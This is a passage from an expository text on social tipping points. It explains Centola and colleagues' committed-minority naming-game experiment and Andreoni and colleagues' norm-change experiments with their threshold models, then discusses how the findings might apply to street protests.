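In the five groups where the accomplices were fewer than 25%, the old name survived, and only 6% of the other members were using the new one at the end. In the five groups with 25% or more, most of the others adopted the new name. The share was between 72% and 100% with minorities of 25% to 27%, and 100% with a minority of 31%. The largest minority that failed was 21%, which is five people in a group of 24, where six people would be 25%. In one pair of groups, the minority that failed had just one fewer accomplice than the minority that succeeded.

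Centola and colleagues explain the figure with a model in which people choose the name they have seen most often in their last 12 interactions. They chose 12 based on earlier experiments on the same website, and the rule correctly predicted about 80% of choices. In threshold terms, everyone has a threshold of one half but applies it to a small sample of recent partners.

The earlier formula for committed starters, p > (x − F(x)) / (1 − F(x)), then gives the critical size. Here x is the share of the whole group using the new name, and F(x) is the chance that the new name makes up most of a sample of 12, plus half the chance of a tie.

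| Share using the new name, x | Chance that an uncommitted person uses it, F(x) | Committed share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2% | 19.1% |
| 25% | 3.4% | 22.3% |
| 30% | 7.8% | 24.1% |
| 32% | 10.3% | 24.2% |
| 35% | 14.9% | 23.6% |
| 40% | 24.7% | 20.4% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 0% |

A minority has to exceed 24.2% to get past the most difficult point. *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* reports the same figure from simulations of large groups. The match is a success for the theory because the critical size follows from how people choose names, not from the results of the ten groups.

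It also means that 25% depends on the details of the game. The next table repeats the calculation with different assumptions.

| Interactions remembered | Preference | Committed share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | 11% |
| 12 | None | 24% |
| 100 | None | 39% |
| 12 | New name worth twice as much | Just under 10% |
| 12 | Old name worth twice as much | 43% |

The supplement's simulations give similar results for the first four cases. For the last, they show only that a committed minority can still succeed. The article says that a bias towards the old convention would require only marginally larger minorities, which may be true of a slight bias but is hard to reconcile with 43%. Centola and colleagues say they don't expect 25% to be universal. Theorists had earlier suggested 10%, while researchers studying women in corporate leadership had suggested 30% or more. Different settings could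 produce all of these values.

### Abandoning a costly norm

The accomplices in that experiment had instructions never to give up, and nobody cared which name won. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) studied when groups would change by themselves to something their members preferred. They divided 1,020 students in San Diego into 54 societies, most with 20 members.

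In every period, the students met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first, everyone earned more by choosing blue, and blue became the norm. Each student then had a chance in each period of coming to prefer green, until eventually everyone did. All the students knew this would happen. But when two paired students chose different colours, both paid a penalty. The penalty was larger for the student whose colour was less common, so whoever tried green first would pay the most.

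The payoffs determine a tipping point. Let q be the share of people choosing green, b the extra pay for choosing green once a person prefers it, and p the maximum penalty. Suppose the penalty for a mismatch is p multiplied by the share of people who chose the other colour. Someone who chooses green has a chance of 1 − q of meeting a person who chose blue and then pays p(1 − q), so the expected penalty is p(1 − q)². For someone who chooses blue, it is pq². Green is worth choosing if b is at least the difference between the two, which is p(1 − 2q). This happens when

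q ≥ 0.5 − 0.5 × b/p

If b is 14% of p, the tipping point is 43%. If it is 40% of p, the tipping point is 30%.

Some people may choose green earlier because they expect their example to speed up the change. Under plausible assumptions about these expectations, the model predicts that societies will abandon blue if the tipping point is below about 35% and keep it otherwise. The researchers ran six societies in each of nine conditions.

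| Condition | Tipping point | Societies that changed to green |
|---|---|---|
| Lower penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Higher benefit | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Students set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Faster feedback about others | 43% | 1 of 6 |
| Smaller societies | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Prize for the earliest to choose the winning colour | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Information about preferences in other societies | 43% | 4 of 6 |
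| Opinion poll in period 14 | 43% | 5 of 6 |

The model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 societies in the first four conditions, the 96% success rate the researchers report. It still predicted well when they estimated people's expectations from half of the conditions and tested it on the rest. They also applied it to Centola and colleagues' ten groups, and it predicted all ten outcomes correctly.

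The model has more difficulty explaining the other conditions. Four of them kept the baseline payoffs, under which nobody had abandoned blue, yet 13 of the 24 societies changed. Andreoni and colleagues attribute this to people's greater confidence that their own example would speed up the change, and estimate that the poll raised this confidence by 345%. They inferred the confidence from the same behaviour it is meant to explain. The explanation is still reasonable, because a poll makes it common knowledge that most people want green.

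The students who could set the penalty themselves raised it over time, especially after losing money in a mismatch, although lowering it would have made change easier. A group can apparently sustain a norm through sanctions its members choose, even when they would all be better off without the norm.

Instigators tended to be more willing to take risks and less fond of conforming. Most of them earned less than they would have if everyone had stayed with blue, even in societies that changed. *Leadership without Leaders* (Margetts, John and colleagues, 2013) reports a separate set of laboratory games in which groups had to raise enough money for a shared benefit. Extraverts and people who believe that they control what happens to them were more willing to start, while agreeable people tended to follow. These findings are early steps towards estimating thresholds from people's characteristics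 before they act, as Granovetter wanted, but none of the studies shows that the same traits would predict who starts a riot.

### From the laboratory to the street

These experiments are good evidence for the mechanism. Groups with the same rules and similar members reached very different outcomes depending on whether they passed a point that the researchers had calculated from payoffs or memory. No historical case offers evidence as clear, because researchers can't repeat an event such as the autumn of 1989 with one more dissident and compare the results.

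Andreoni and colleagues chose payoffs that put the tipping point in their experiment at 23%, 30% or 43%. Their 43% and Centola and colleagues' 25% are different quantities. The 43% is the share of all members choosing green, whatever their reasons, while the 25% is the share who must be committed before anyone else has responded to them.

Both games also rewarded players for doing what others did, so they left out the free riding that may have kept some of the Hong Kong students at home. In the naming game, nobody could benefit from a new name while still using the old one. Players also had to choose something in every round, whereas most people respond to a protest by doing nothing. The games had no government watching the groups and deciding when to intervene.

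Fear of arrest alone would raise the tipping point. Suppose choosing green in Andreoni and colleagues' game also cost a fixed amount, regardless of how many others chose it. The benefit b would fall by that amount. In the condition with a tipping point of 30%, a cost equal to half the benefit would raise it to 40%, where their model predicts that no society will change. A cost larger than the benefit would raise it above 50%. If the risk of arrest fell as the crowd grew, the people who went first would face the greatest risk.

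One successful campaign would also be an unreliable guide to the next. *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021) presents a threshold model in which the same intervention can tip one population, have little effect on another and produce a backlash in a third, depending on how demanding the behaviour is and how much people care about fairness. An organiser who recruited 25% of a city because of the naming game result might have far more people than the protest needed, or too few.
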